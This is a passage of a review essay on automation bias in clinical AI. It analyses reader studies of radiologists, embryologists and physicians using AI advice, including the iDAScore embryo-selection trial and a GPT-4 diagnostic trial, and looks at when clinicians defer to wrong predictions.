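
Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the program's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by level of experience, and the table shows them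 alongside those of Gaube and colleagues.

| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube: radiologists | about 90% | about 50% | 40 |
| Gaube: other physicians | about 75% | about 38% | 38 |
| Dratsch: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Dratsch: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Dratsch: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |

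These differences are large, but neither experiment included an unaided reading, so part of each may reflect mistakes that readers would have made alone. A program that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also much less accurate than any a hospital would buy, and it is not obvious which way this biases the result. An attentive reader had 12 chances to notice an error and stop trusting the suggestions, far more than a radiologist with a better program would have.

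Researchers can also make the AI err systematically. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports one such experiment with 572 clinicians, on pneumonia and similar illnesses.

### Why good predictions did not raise average accuracy

The most thorough of these experiments used the real output of CheXpert, an AI program from 2019, with no planted errors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the latest version of their 2023 paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They used a slider to give the probability that an abnormality was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results concern two findings: cloudy areas in the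 lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. To see how the same person's judgement changed, the investigators had 33 others read 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Five chest specialists provided the reference answers, and an abnormality counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

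The AI had an AUC of 0.85. The AUC is the chance that a reader or program gives a higher score to a random patient with the abnormality than to a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AI did better than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 0.88. But radiologists with the AI were on average no closer to the specialists' verdict than radiologists without it. The predictions did influence them, reducing the distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. The clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought the radiologists 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict.

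Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but got worse when its prediction was intermediate. They also improved when they had been unsure before seeing the prediction, and got worse when they had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how a radiologist combines her own judgement with the prediction:

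log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The radiologist's own odds come from her reading without the AI. The AI evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such a prediction is among patients with the abnormality than among patients without it. An ideal reader would calculate this ratio for X-rays that look the same to her as this one. She would also give a weight of 1 to both the AI evidence (*b*) and her own odds (*d*). The estimates for real radiologists were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

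Automation neglect alone would not have made anyone worse off. A radiologist who moves her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, changes fewer decisions than she should, though the ideal reader would also have made every change she makes. But the equation fitted the data best when it also assumed that radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own, which can move an estimate in the wrong direction.

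Suppose that 10% of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs, and that a program whose percentages are accurate gives one patient a 30% chance of having one. By itself, this prediction suggests disease, because it is three times the usual rate. But the radiologist has already noticed a shadow and puts the chance at 50%. When a shadow like this is a real abnormality, the program usually gives it much more than 30%, so she should lower her estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would instead raise it to about 59%. In their experiment, predictions between 20% and 60% raised radiologists' estimates on average, when an ideal reader would have lowered them.

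Agarwal and colleagues then sorted the readings by the probability a radiologist would reach if she ignored the overlap. In the table, error means the distance between the probability the radiologist actually gave and the specialists' verdict (0 or 1). The average error in the whole experiment was 0.22.

| If she ignores the overlap, she moves | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change with ideal use |
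|---|---|---|---|
| in the right direction, no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| in the right direction, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes come to almost zero (+0.002). Ideal use would have lowered the error by about 0.077, or roughly a third. That figure is approximate because it depends on a machine-learning model's estimate of what an ideal reader would conclude, but the radiologists clearly missed a large potential improvement.

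Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. Radiologists took 4% longer with the AI, and a bonus for accuracy, offered to a random subset of them, made no significant difference. Most of them didn't distrust the program either. They had seen its output for 50 example patients before they began, and only 16% of those who answered the final survey thought it inaccurate. They also did about as well as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, which partly answers the objection that people read images differently when they know they are in a study and no patient depends on them.

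The reference answers are easier to criticise, because a radiologist who sees something that most of the five specialists missed is counted as wrong. However, the results held under several other definitions of the right answer. The experiment also set no time limit. If the attention account is right, wrong advice should do more harm to a reader in a hurry. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) studied that situation in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*.

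If uncertain AI predictions do harm, a hospital could hide them. In a 2023 crossover experiment, 40 clinicians examined MRI scans of 200 anterior cruciate ligaments, which stabilise the knee, and looked for ruptures with and without AI. The AI improved their diagnoses overall but sometimes misled them. The investigators modelled when the AI was likely to correct or mislead a clinician, and proposed withholding its diagnosis when it was likely to mislead. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a simulation, suggests that withholding predictions helps when the clinician is more accurate than the AI, but that showing them all is better when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues go further and would send most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

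### Novices and experts

Novices make more errors that an AI could correct, but they also have less knowledge for recognizing bad advice. One would therefore expect AI to both help and mislead them the most.

Tschandl and colleagues found some evidence that less experienced readers gain more from AI advice. Readers in the least experienced group changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI output, and experts changed 14.7%. Experts gained 13.4 points on lesions they were unsure about and nothing on those they were confident about. The investigators inferred confidence from how fast a reader answered. But the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain between readers. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), too, the radiologists with little experience gained most, but overall accuracy rose only from 75.4%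 to 78.3%, and the change was not significant.

The evidence on wrong advice is stronger but not uniform. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and inexperienced ones lost 60. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found an even clearer difference by experience. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, and in some scans the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

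Expertise fully protected readers against false aneurysms but not against false BI-RADS categories, perhaps because the aneurysm readers had an easier check to make. An expert who looks at the marked vessel can recognise a normal variation, but choosing between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can sway the reader without pointing to a specific feature.

In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was lower after wrong advice than after right advice, by about the same amount for radiologists and for the less expert group, physicians from internal and emergency medicine. The less expert group was right less often than the radiologists after both kinds of advice. This comparison is between specialties, though, and many in both groups were early in their careers.

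Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, present the strongest evidence against a simple rule for which radiologists AI helps. They studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks, using data from the experiment that Agarwal and colleagues ran. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict whether the AI helped a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues report that unaided accuracy didn't predict this either, though it would have if the AI mainly helped people who make more mistakes. In Agarwal and colleagues' own analysis, 48% of radiologists improved with the AI, so a department that bought such a program would help about half of its staff, while the rest would stay the same or get worse.

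The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to, because Dratsch and colleagues isolated the response to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of all the advice. Suppose that in 10 cases only the AI is right and in another 10 only the reader is. A novice with a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.5 corrects eight errors and abandons five right answers. An expert with a RAIR of 0.5 and an RSR of 0.8 corrects five errors and abandons two right answers. Both gain three correct answers, but the novice follows wrong advice two and a half times as often.

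The two experiments also covered different ranges of experience. The 11 inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, while Agarwal and colleagues recruited working radiologists. Experience may protect readers a lot in the first year or two and little more after that. Years are also a rough measure of skill. A 2025 reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* sorted its 41 readers into experience groups by their scores on introductory tests.

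Knowing one's own limits may matter more than either. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who suggest that people do well with AI if they can judge when to trust themselves. It would also explain why seniority is a poor guide to who benefits, since some senior radiologists are overconfident and some junior ones know their limits well.

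Novices are probably easier to mislead, at least at the very beginning of their training, but whether they gain most overall from AI advice is much less certain. The differences within each group are too large for a hospital to decide by seniority who should work with AI. More than a quarter of the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment missed both cases in which the advice was wrong, and some of them had high accuracy overall.

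### Studies of 2025 and 2026

Newer studies don't suggest that the pattern has changed. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis on three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for junior radiologists, senior radiologists, or both together. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) compared junior and senior clinicians who both had AI support. The juniors still did worse after adjustment for the type of scan, so the AI had not made up for their lack of experience.

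These results are weaker evidence about the newest AI than their publication dates suggest. A 2026 meta-analysis pools experiments from earlier years, and Agarwal and colleagues' paper of August 2026 is based on a program from 2019. The 2025 dermatology model was new, but its developers drew the images for their reader study from the same public test set that Tschandl and colleagues used five years earlier. None of these studies gave the same clinicians an older and a newer program for the same images, which would be the most direct test of whether stronger AI makes a difference.

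The recent study *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why residents changed a BI-RADS category after seeing the AI output. Some said that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. Residents in both groups may end up with the right category, but only those in the first have learned something about the image itself, which puts them in a position to notice when the AI is wrong.

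The mammography results of Dratsch and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how a better program would change readers' accuracy. The program was wrong in 30% of their 40 test images, and at that error rate their results give an overall accuracy of 62% for inexperienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. If the program were wrong in only 3% of cases and readers responded to it in the same way, these figures would rise to 78% and 81%. The inexperienced readers would nearly catch up on average, but they would still be right only about a fifth of the time when the program was wrong, and probably less often, because people tend to check a reliable program less.

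The fewer errors a program makes, the harder they are to study in a reader study with a realistic mix of patients. Half of the women in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 in a screening programme. If a program misses one cancer in ten, a screening radiologist would have to read about 20,000 mammograms to see 12 cancers that the program missed, whereas Dratsch and colleagues included 12 wrong suggestions in a set of 40 mammograms.

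## Embryologists choosing embryos with AI

Researchers seldom have a reliable answer for an embryo, as they do for a skin lesion or an X-ray in a reader study. A woman in IVF treatment may have five blastocysts, but her clinic will usually transfer only one at a time. An embryologist ranks them by appearance, a doctor transfers the top-ranked one, and the laboratory freezes any others good enough to keep. Some weeks later, an ultrasound shows whether there is a fetal heartbeat.

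Many laboratories use the Gardner system, which gives a blastocyst a number for how far it has expanded and a letter each for the quality of its inner cell mass, which becomes the fetus, and its trophectoderm, which becomes part of the placenta. A 4AA blastocyst ranks above a 4BB, but a woman may have several with the same grade. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026) cites a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one embryo for transfer in 100 cases, and all ten agreed in only half of them.

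Developers hope that AI will make the ranking more consistent and more accurate. Vitrolife makes the EmbryoScope incubator and iDAScore, a program that uses the incubator's time-lapse images to score an embryo's chance of leading to a pregnancy. In *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, Salih, Austin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 20 studies published up to January 2022 and found that AI outperformed embryologists in all of them. But none of the studies had tested an AI prospectively in a clinic, and the review did not compare embryologists who had AI advice with those who had none.

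### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an embryologist prefers embryo A, but the program gives embryo B a higher score. She defers to the program, the doctor transfers B, and the woman does not become pregnant. This was overreliance only if A would have led to a pregnancy, and nobody knows whether it would have. B may have been the better embryo and failed for another reason, such as the state of the uterus. If B had succeeded, A might have succeeded too, in which case the choice would have made no difference.

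One case can therefore almost never show that an embryologist relied too much on the AI, and even many cases may not be enough. Suppose that when the embryologist and the AI choose different embryos, the embryologist's choice leads to pregnancy in 50% of transfers and the AI's choice in 45%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a clinic would have to pick at random between the two choices in about 3,100 such disagreements.

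Later transfers of frozen embryos reveal some of the missing outcomes, but they give a misleading sample. If B fails, the doctor may transfer A next, and the embryologist learns how A does. If B succeeds, A may stay in the freezer for years. She therefore mostly learns about the second choice when the first has failed, which makes whoever made the first choice, the program or herself, look worse.

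The harm from a wrong choice is also smaller than in cancer screening, where a missed tumour keeps growing. Dirican points out that ranking changes the order in which embryos are transferred, not which embryos are available. If a woman eventually has every viable embryo transferred, the ranking cannot change her overall chance of a child, but it can change how many transfers she needs and how long she waits. That still matters to a woman who may run out of money or patience. The harm would be greater if a laboratory discarded embryos because of a low score.

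Developers face the same gap in their data. The version of iDAScore in the largest trial was trained on 115,832 embryos, but only 14,644 of them (about one in eight) had been transferred with a known outcome. The editorial *Moving from subjectivity to standardization?* (Martel and Franasiak, 2026) describes a comparison on embryos that clinics had already selected for transfer. For transfers on day 5, the AUC for predicting a fetal heartbeat was 0.59 for an AI score and 0.55 for manual grading. Both are little better than guessing, partly because embryologists had already excluded the embryos that looked worst.

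### Simulated patients

Researchers can work around the missing outcomes by creating hypothetical patients from embryos whose outcomes they know. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Clinical Efficacy and Trust in AI-Assisted Embryo Ranking*, gave 61 embryologists 90 questions, each with pictures of four day-5 embryos. One of the four had led to a pregnancy and three had not, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The embryologists ranked the four without help, then ranked them again with scores from an AI system made by Kai Health, a Korean company.

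Their first choice was right on 38% of the questions without AI and 50% with it. The AI alone was right on 66%. The 31 juniors, who had 1.6 years of experience on average, improved from 37% to 52%, and the 30 seniors, who had 13.2 years on average, improved from 40% to 50%. The seniors were significantly better than the juniors without AI, but the groups did not differ significantly with it.

Agreement also rose, from 0.355 to 0.527 among juniors and from 0.440 to 0.524 among seniors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because people who see the same scores tend to choose the same embryo whether or not the scores are right.

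Kim and colleagues also calculated an "AI trust level" for each embryologist. It is 0 for someone whose changes took no account of the AI and 1 for someone who changed their rankings to match the AI's as closely as possible. Despite its name, it measures behaviour, and it counts moves towards the AI's advice whether that advice was right or wrong. Junior embryologists averaged 0.58 and senior embryologists 0.44. Those with higher trust levels scored better, which was bound to happen because the AI was much more accurate than they were.

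If the trust level is roughly the share of disagreements in which an embryologist switched to the AI's choice, one can estimate how the embryologists would have scored by switching at random. The AI was right on 59 questions, and juniors without AI averaged 33.5. A junior who switched in a random 58% of disagreements would close 58% of that gap and score 48.3. The juniors actually scored 46.6. Seniors would have scored 46.2 by switching at random, and they actually scored 44.8. These are group averages, so the small shortfalls mean little, but there is no sign that the embryologists recognised the questions on which the AI was wrong. They improved because they often followed a program that did better on this test than they did.

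The test also favoured the program. Its developers had trained it on other images from the same collection of Korean clinics. The embryologists had to judge single pictures at a fixed focus, with varying colour and magnification, whereas at work they can look at an embryo from several angles. The four embryos in a question were matched for the woman's age group (under 37, or 37 and over), but an embryo could still be the wrong answer because of the woman rather than anything visible in the picture.

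The embryologists' unaided accuracy was only 32% on the 70 questions where all four embryos were at the same stage of development, compared with 61% on the other 20, where the stages could differ. Much of their skill seems to lie in spotting the embryo that has developed furthest.

The round with AI directly followed the round without it, and no control group answered again without the scores. A second look alone probably would not have added 12 points. But the scores were the only new information, and the embryologists were told to consider them, so they may have followed the AI more readily than they would at work. Kai Health also ran the study. The first author held stock options in the company, and the corresponding author was a shareholder.

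In a 2021 experiment, fourteen embryologists chose between two euploid embryos, only one of which had implanted, in each of 200 pairs. They picked the embryo that had implanted in 65.5% of pairs without AI and 73.6% with it, and all of them improved, regardless of experience. The algorithm had scored 75.3% in an earlier test, so following it most of the time could explain the whole gain here too. Several of the investigators had a patent pending on the work.

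Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, judged choices by the embryos' chromosomes instead of by pregnancies. A genetic test can show whether an embryo is euploid without a transfer, so every embryo can be assessed, including those that a clinic would have passed over. This standard is only partial, because a correct choice would still often fail. In a study that Palmer and colleagues cite, about 65% of euploid embryos led to a live birth.

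Nineteen embryologists each assessed up to 150 simulated patients, with two to five embryo images per patient. They chose the embryo they thought most likely to be euploid, saw ratings from an AI system called ERICA, and chose again. ERICA rates each embryo from "optimal" to "poor" based on a single image. The embryologists' first choice was euploid in 49% of cases, compared with 52% for ERICA and 40% for random choice. The difference between ERICA and the embryologists was statistically significant but small. On average, the embryologists needed 1.77 attempts to find a euploid embryo, compared with 1.73 for ERICA.

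Many embryologists changed their minds after seeing ERICA's ratings, but Palmer and colleagues found no significant net gain or loss. The tests they report on this point compare junior, intermediate and experienced embryologists with one another, not choices before and after the advice. Palmer and colleagues also don't report the share of final choices that were euploid. Even with many changed choices, a large gain was unlikely. If an embryologist adopts ERICA's choice in half of all disagreements, regardless of which choice is right, she gains half of the three-point difference, or 1.5 points.

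| Experiment | Correct answer | Chance | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment | the one of two that implanted | 50% | 65.5% | 73.6% | 75.3% (earlier test) |
| Kim and colleagues | the one of four that led to pregnancy | 25% | 38% | 50% | 66% |
| Palmer and colleagues | a euploid embryo among two to five | 40% | 49% | not given | 52% |

The embryologists in Palmer and colleagues' experiment learned after every case whether the embryo they chose was euploid, and 13 of the 19 completed all 150 cases. This gave them a chance to learn, which Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments, but the main thing they could learn was that ERICA was about as good as they were. To benefit more, they would have had to learn which kinds of embryo ERICA misjudges, and an overall rating reveals little about this.

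Palmer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tools like ERICA can make embryo selection more reliable, but their results on the final choices do not show this. Six of them had stakes in companies that develop IVF technology, including the owner of the patent on the simulation software. Their negative finding on combined judgement is more credible because it went against their hypothesis and their commercial interest.

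### The randomised trial

*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports the only published randomised trial of deep learning for embryo selection. Between January 2020 and September 2022, 14 clinics in Australia and Europe enrolled 1,066 women under 42 who had at least two early blastocysts on day 5. An embryologist graded each woman's embryos and recorded which one to transfer. A computer then randomly assigned the woman to a group. In the control group, the doctor transferred the embryologist's choice. In the other group, the doctor transferred the embryo that iDAScore, the deep learning model, scored highest.

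The pregnancy rate was 46.5% with iDAScore and 48.2% with standard grading. The live birth rates were 39.8% and 43.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The trial was meant to show noninferiority, meaning that a new method is no more than slightly worse than the old one. The investigators had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points in the pregnancy rate, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −5. The interval ran from −7.7 to 4.3, which meant the trial could not rule out an unacceptable loss or show that there was any loss.

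Illingworth and colleagues partly blame the control group's pregnancy rate, which was much higher than the 35.4% they had expected. But that rate widened the interval only a little. With 533 women in each group, the interval extends about 6 points in each direction, so the AI would have had to do at least one point better than the embryologists to be found noninferior. They had calculated the trial's size assuming that iDAScore would raise the pregnancy rate by 5 points. They now estimate that showing noninferiority would require about 7,800 women if the true difference is −1.7 points.

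Later papers have described the result too favourably. Palmer and colleagues write that the trial demonstrated noninferiority, but it did not. *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), a committee opinion of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, gives the main result correctly but adds that the study showed no harm from AI selection. The trial did not demonstrate harm, but its data are compatible with a loss of up to 7.7 points.

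In a freeze-all cycle, the laboratory freezes all the embryos, and the doctor transfers the best one later. Among women in these cycles, 49.5% became pregnant with iDAScore and 61.3% with standard grading, a significant difference. With fresh embryos, the AI group had a slightly higher pregnancy rate (48.1% against 44.5%), but the difference was not significant. Perhaps iDAScore gives higher scores to embryos that tolerate freezing and thawing poorly. Women in freeze-all cycles also had more blastocysts to choose from, although the number of blastocysts did not significantly affect the results elsewhere in the analysis. The freeze-all result could also be due to chance, because the control group's 61.3% was remarkably high and the investigators examined several subgroups. The difference is large enough to investigate before clinics rely on this version of the program for frozen transfers.

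In the iDAScore group, the program and the embryologist had picked the same embryo for 65.8% of the women. The method of selection could not affect the outcome for these women, so any effect of the AI had to come from the other third. A difference of −1.7 points among all women corresponds to about −5 points among those for whom the two disagreed, with an interval from roughly −23 to +13. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about whether the embryologist or the AI tends to be right when they disagree, which an embryologist would need to know to decide when to defer.

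When iDAScore and the embryologist disagreed, 44.7% of the women became pregnant, compared with 48.3% when they agreed. This does not show that overruling the embryologist did harm, because nobody transferred her choice when they disagreed. For a better answer, the investigators could run iDAScore on the control group's stored images to find the women for whom it would have chosen a different embryo, then compare them with the 179 women who received iDAScore's choice instead of the embryologist's.

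Even that analysis would not measure reliance, because the embryologists never saw a score before they chose and could not overrule the program once it had chosen. They had no chance to defer to the AI or resist it, so the trial has neither a RAIR nor an RSR. Measuring deference would require a third group, in which the embryologist sees the scores and makes the final decision.

The clearest benefit was speed. In a substudy of 38 patients, choosing an embryo took 21 seconds per patient with iDAScore and 208 seconds with standard grading. But the 21 seconds cover only opening the file and finding the highest score. An embryologist who assessed the embryos herself before accepting the program's choice would use up most of the time saved, so a laboratory that plans on the full saving is in effect deciding that nobody will check the ranking. Vitrolife funded the trial and its employees helped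 design it and write it up, although independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

### Why the simulations and the trial differ

In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the AI beat the embryologists by 28 points, but in the trial, patients whose embryos were chosen with AI had slightly fewer pregnancies. The two studies used different programs and different tasks. The simulation always had one successful embryo and three failures from different women. In a clinic, the embryos are siblings from the same incubator, and several may be equally good. A program can score well in the simulation by using differences between women or clinics that don't help rank one woman's embryos.

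The embryologists in the trial were also harder to outperform. They could examine the embryos themselves, and all 14 clinics followed the same written scheme for ranking the grades. Illingworth and colleagues suggest that following this scheme may have contributed to the high pregnancy rates. If so, laboratories may be able to get some of the consistency they hope for from AI by adopting a stricter protocol.

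iDAScore may still choose better than an embryologist. The trial's interval is compatible with an advantage of about 13 points when the two disagree, but the trial makes an advantage as large as the one in the simulation unlikely. The simulations are better evidence that embryologists often change their choices when they see AI scores, because the simulations measured those changes directly. Whether the changes help patients depends on how well the program ranks sibling embryos, and a trial with real pregnancies deserves more weight on that question.

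Both the trial and Kim and colleagues' simulation used programs from before 2025. *AI-based embryo ranking can match or improve traditional assessments* (Cimadomo and Fiorentino, 2026) compared two versions of an AI model with conventional methods. The newer version ranked a euploid embryo first in 68% of cases, the older version in 62%, the Gardner score in 58%, and random choice in 44%. The best conventional method, which also took the timing of development into account, reached 64%, only four points below the newer AI. Every method sometimes ranked an aneuploid embryo first even when the woman had a euploid one. Newer software may give better advice, but no randomised trial has yet shown that it leads to more pregnancies.

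### Experience and agreement with iDAScore

Martel and Franasiak discuss a 2026 study by Berntsen and colleagues of 1,321 treatment cycles at one American clinic. The embryologists' first choice matched the top choice of the program iDAScore version 2 in 58.6% of cycles. Matches were more common among embryologists with at least five years of experience than among their juniors, and less common as the number of usable embryos rose. Fetal heartbeats were more common when the two choices matched. Berntsen and colleagues suggest that the program could help train or assist junior embryologists, particularly for patients with four to eight euploid embryos.

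That is plausible, since a program that often agrees with the best embryologists in the laboratory could bring the others closer to their level. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that juniors gained more than seniors. But the experiments of 2021 and 2025 found no such difference by experience, and Berntsen and colleagues' study was retrospective and did not test assistance. Agreement may also indicate an easy case. The embryologist and the program will both pick an embryo that clearly looks best, and it will probably do well whoever chose it. They will disagree more often when the candidates look alike or all look poor, and pregnancies may be rarer in those cases whichever embryo is transferred first.

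Vitrolife's *iDAScore & embryologist experience* (2026) presents the study under the heading of reducing variability. A laboratory that measured quality by agreement with iDAScore would reduce variability, but it would also reward embryologists for deferring to the program, even when it was wrong. Martel and Franasiak call for research on whether agreement is a useful benchmark and whether it leads to more live births.

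Two methods of assessing embryos can also agree closely overall but differ on which embryo to transfer first. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) reports that Ella Krasnitsky of Assuta Medical Center presented a comparison of Gardner grades with iDAScore for more than 10,500 blastocysts. Overall agreement was high, and 70.7% of the embryos had both a good grade and a high score. But if a woman has three such embryos, the two methods may still rank them differently.

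### Professional advice and the missing experiment

ASRM's committee recommends caution. It thinks AI grading currently benefits only laboratory workflow, and wants more prospective studies, including randomised trials, before clinics adopt it widely. It also warns of commercial pressure from AI companies and from clinics that advertise unproven benefits. Dirican similarly advises clinics to present AI selection as a workflow tool, not as a way to improve fertility.

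Dirican expects embryologists to verify the program's output and decide the borderline cases themselves. This assumes they can tell when the program is wrong, which the simulations give little reason to believe. Someone checking one patient at a time would also miss some kinds of error. *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model* (2025), a retrospective study, found that higher iDAScores were associated with more pregnancies and live births, but also found a difference in the babies' sex ratio. Illingworth and colleagues found no significant difference in sex ratio in their trial. If a program did favour one sex, the embryologist could not tell from the images, and the clinic would have to check its birth records.

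Martel and Franasiak prefer programs that show how they reach a score, particularly for juniors. *EmbryoProfiler* (2026) describes such a program, which grades different features of the embryo separately. Users reported that the grades helped them to assess embryos confidently, but this does not show that they would notice a wrong grade.

*Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, a 2026 review, warns that embryologists may rely too much on AI rankings, particularly when the predictions look accurate but are hard to interpret. PubMed and arXiv list no experiment that tested this by giving embryologists deliberately wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists. Nobody has measured how often an embryologist gives up a good choice because a program ranks another embryo higher.

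Researchers could find out without planting any errors, because both programs already made them. Kai Health's program chose the wrong embryo in about a third of the questions, and ERICA's first choice was aneuploid in almost half of the simulated patients. Both experiments recorded the embryologist's first choice, the AI's rating and the final choice for embryos with known outcomes, so Kim and colleagues and Palmer and colleagues could calculate RAIR and RSR from their existing data.

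## Experiments with language models and doctors

An embryologist who doubts an embryo score has little to go on except the embryo itself. An LLM can give reasons and respond to objections, so a doctor can compare its reasoning with what she knows about the patient. That should make some errors easier to catch, but the conclusion can be wrong even when all the reasons are true. For example, an LLM might suggest a blood clot in the lung when a patient is breathless after a long flight, citing the flight, the fast pulse and the clear chest X-ray. The doctor confirms all three, but the patient is actually breathless from anaemia and has had black stools for a week, a sign of internal bleeding. Checking the LLM's reasons would not lead the doctor to ask about the stools.

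An explanation can also make an AI's answer more persuasive. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a researcher reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, and that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw an LLM's explanation first.

Doctors can also ask an LLM whatever they like, so two doctors with the same patient may get different advice. One might paste in the whole case, while another says which drug she thinks is unsafe and asks whether she is right. If the second doctor makes a mistake, the cause may be her question, the LLM's answer or how she read it. This freedom makes reliance hard to measure, because RAIR and RSR require advice that investigators know to be right or wrong. Some experiments therefore give every doctor the same prepared answer, which is less realistic but makes the results easier to interpret.

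LLMs advise on treatment as well as diagnosis. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* describes management reasoning as choosing tests and a care plan that take account of guidelines, the patient's preferences and the limits of the health system. Researchers have studied how to evaluate this reasoning much less than they have studied diagnosis, largely because several plans may be reasonable for the same patient.

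### How investigators score a written case

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) used six cases based on real patients, each with a history, examination findings and laboratory results. The cases were unpublished, so the LLM could not have seen them in training. They also replaced phrases that would give a diagnosis away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

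For each case, a physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know whether the physician had used an LLM gave 1 point for each plausible diagnosis, up to 2 for the findings in favour of it, and up to 2 for the findings against it, for a maximum of 15 points across the three diagnoses. The final diagnosis was worth only 2 points, with 1 for an answer that was plausible or not specific enough.

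This scoring gives credit for careful reasoning even when the final answer is wrong, which makes sense if the aim is to measure reasoning. But it also rewards writing things down, so a physician who considers a finding and rejects it in her head gets no credit for it, while an LLM that lists every finding gets full marks. A difference in score may therefore be larger or smaller than the difference in how many patients would get the right diagnosis.

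### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh and colleagues ran their trial at the end of 2023 with 50 physicians, about half of them still in specialist training. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Each physician had an hour to work through as many of the six cases as they could.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources only, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and after adjustment it scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. This estimate is imprecise (2 to 30 points) because GPT-4 went through the six cases only three times.

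The trial is only weak evidence that LLMs don't help doctors diagnose, though it is often cited for this. Its results are compatible with a benefit of several points, and the odds of at least a partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, though the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0. The trial does show that physicians who could consult the LLM gained little of its advantage on these cases.

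The chat transcripts show that every physician in the LLM group used the model, although the investigators lost three of the 25. The physicians may have written poor prompts, anchored on a first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The prompts certainly differed, because the researchers had refined theirs in advance and entered each complete case with its questions, while the physicians received no training in writing prompts. The scoring may also have contributed, because a physician who reads a thorough answer and types a short summary of it loses points without making a worse decision.

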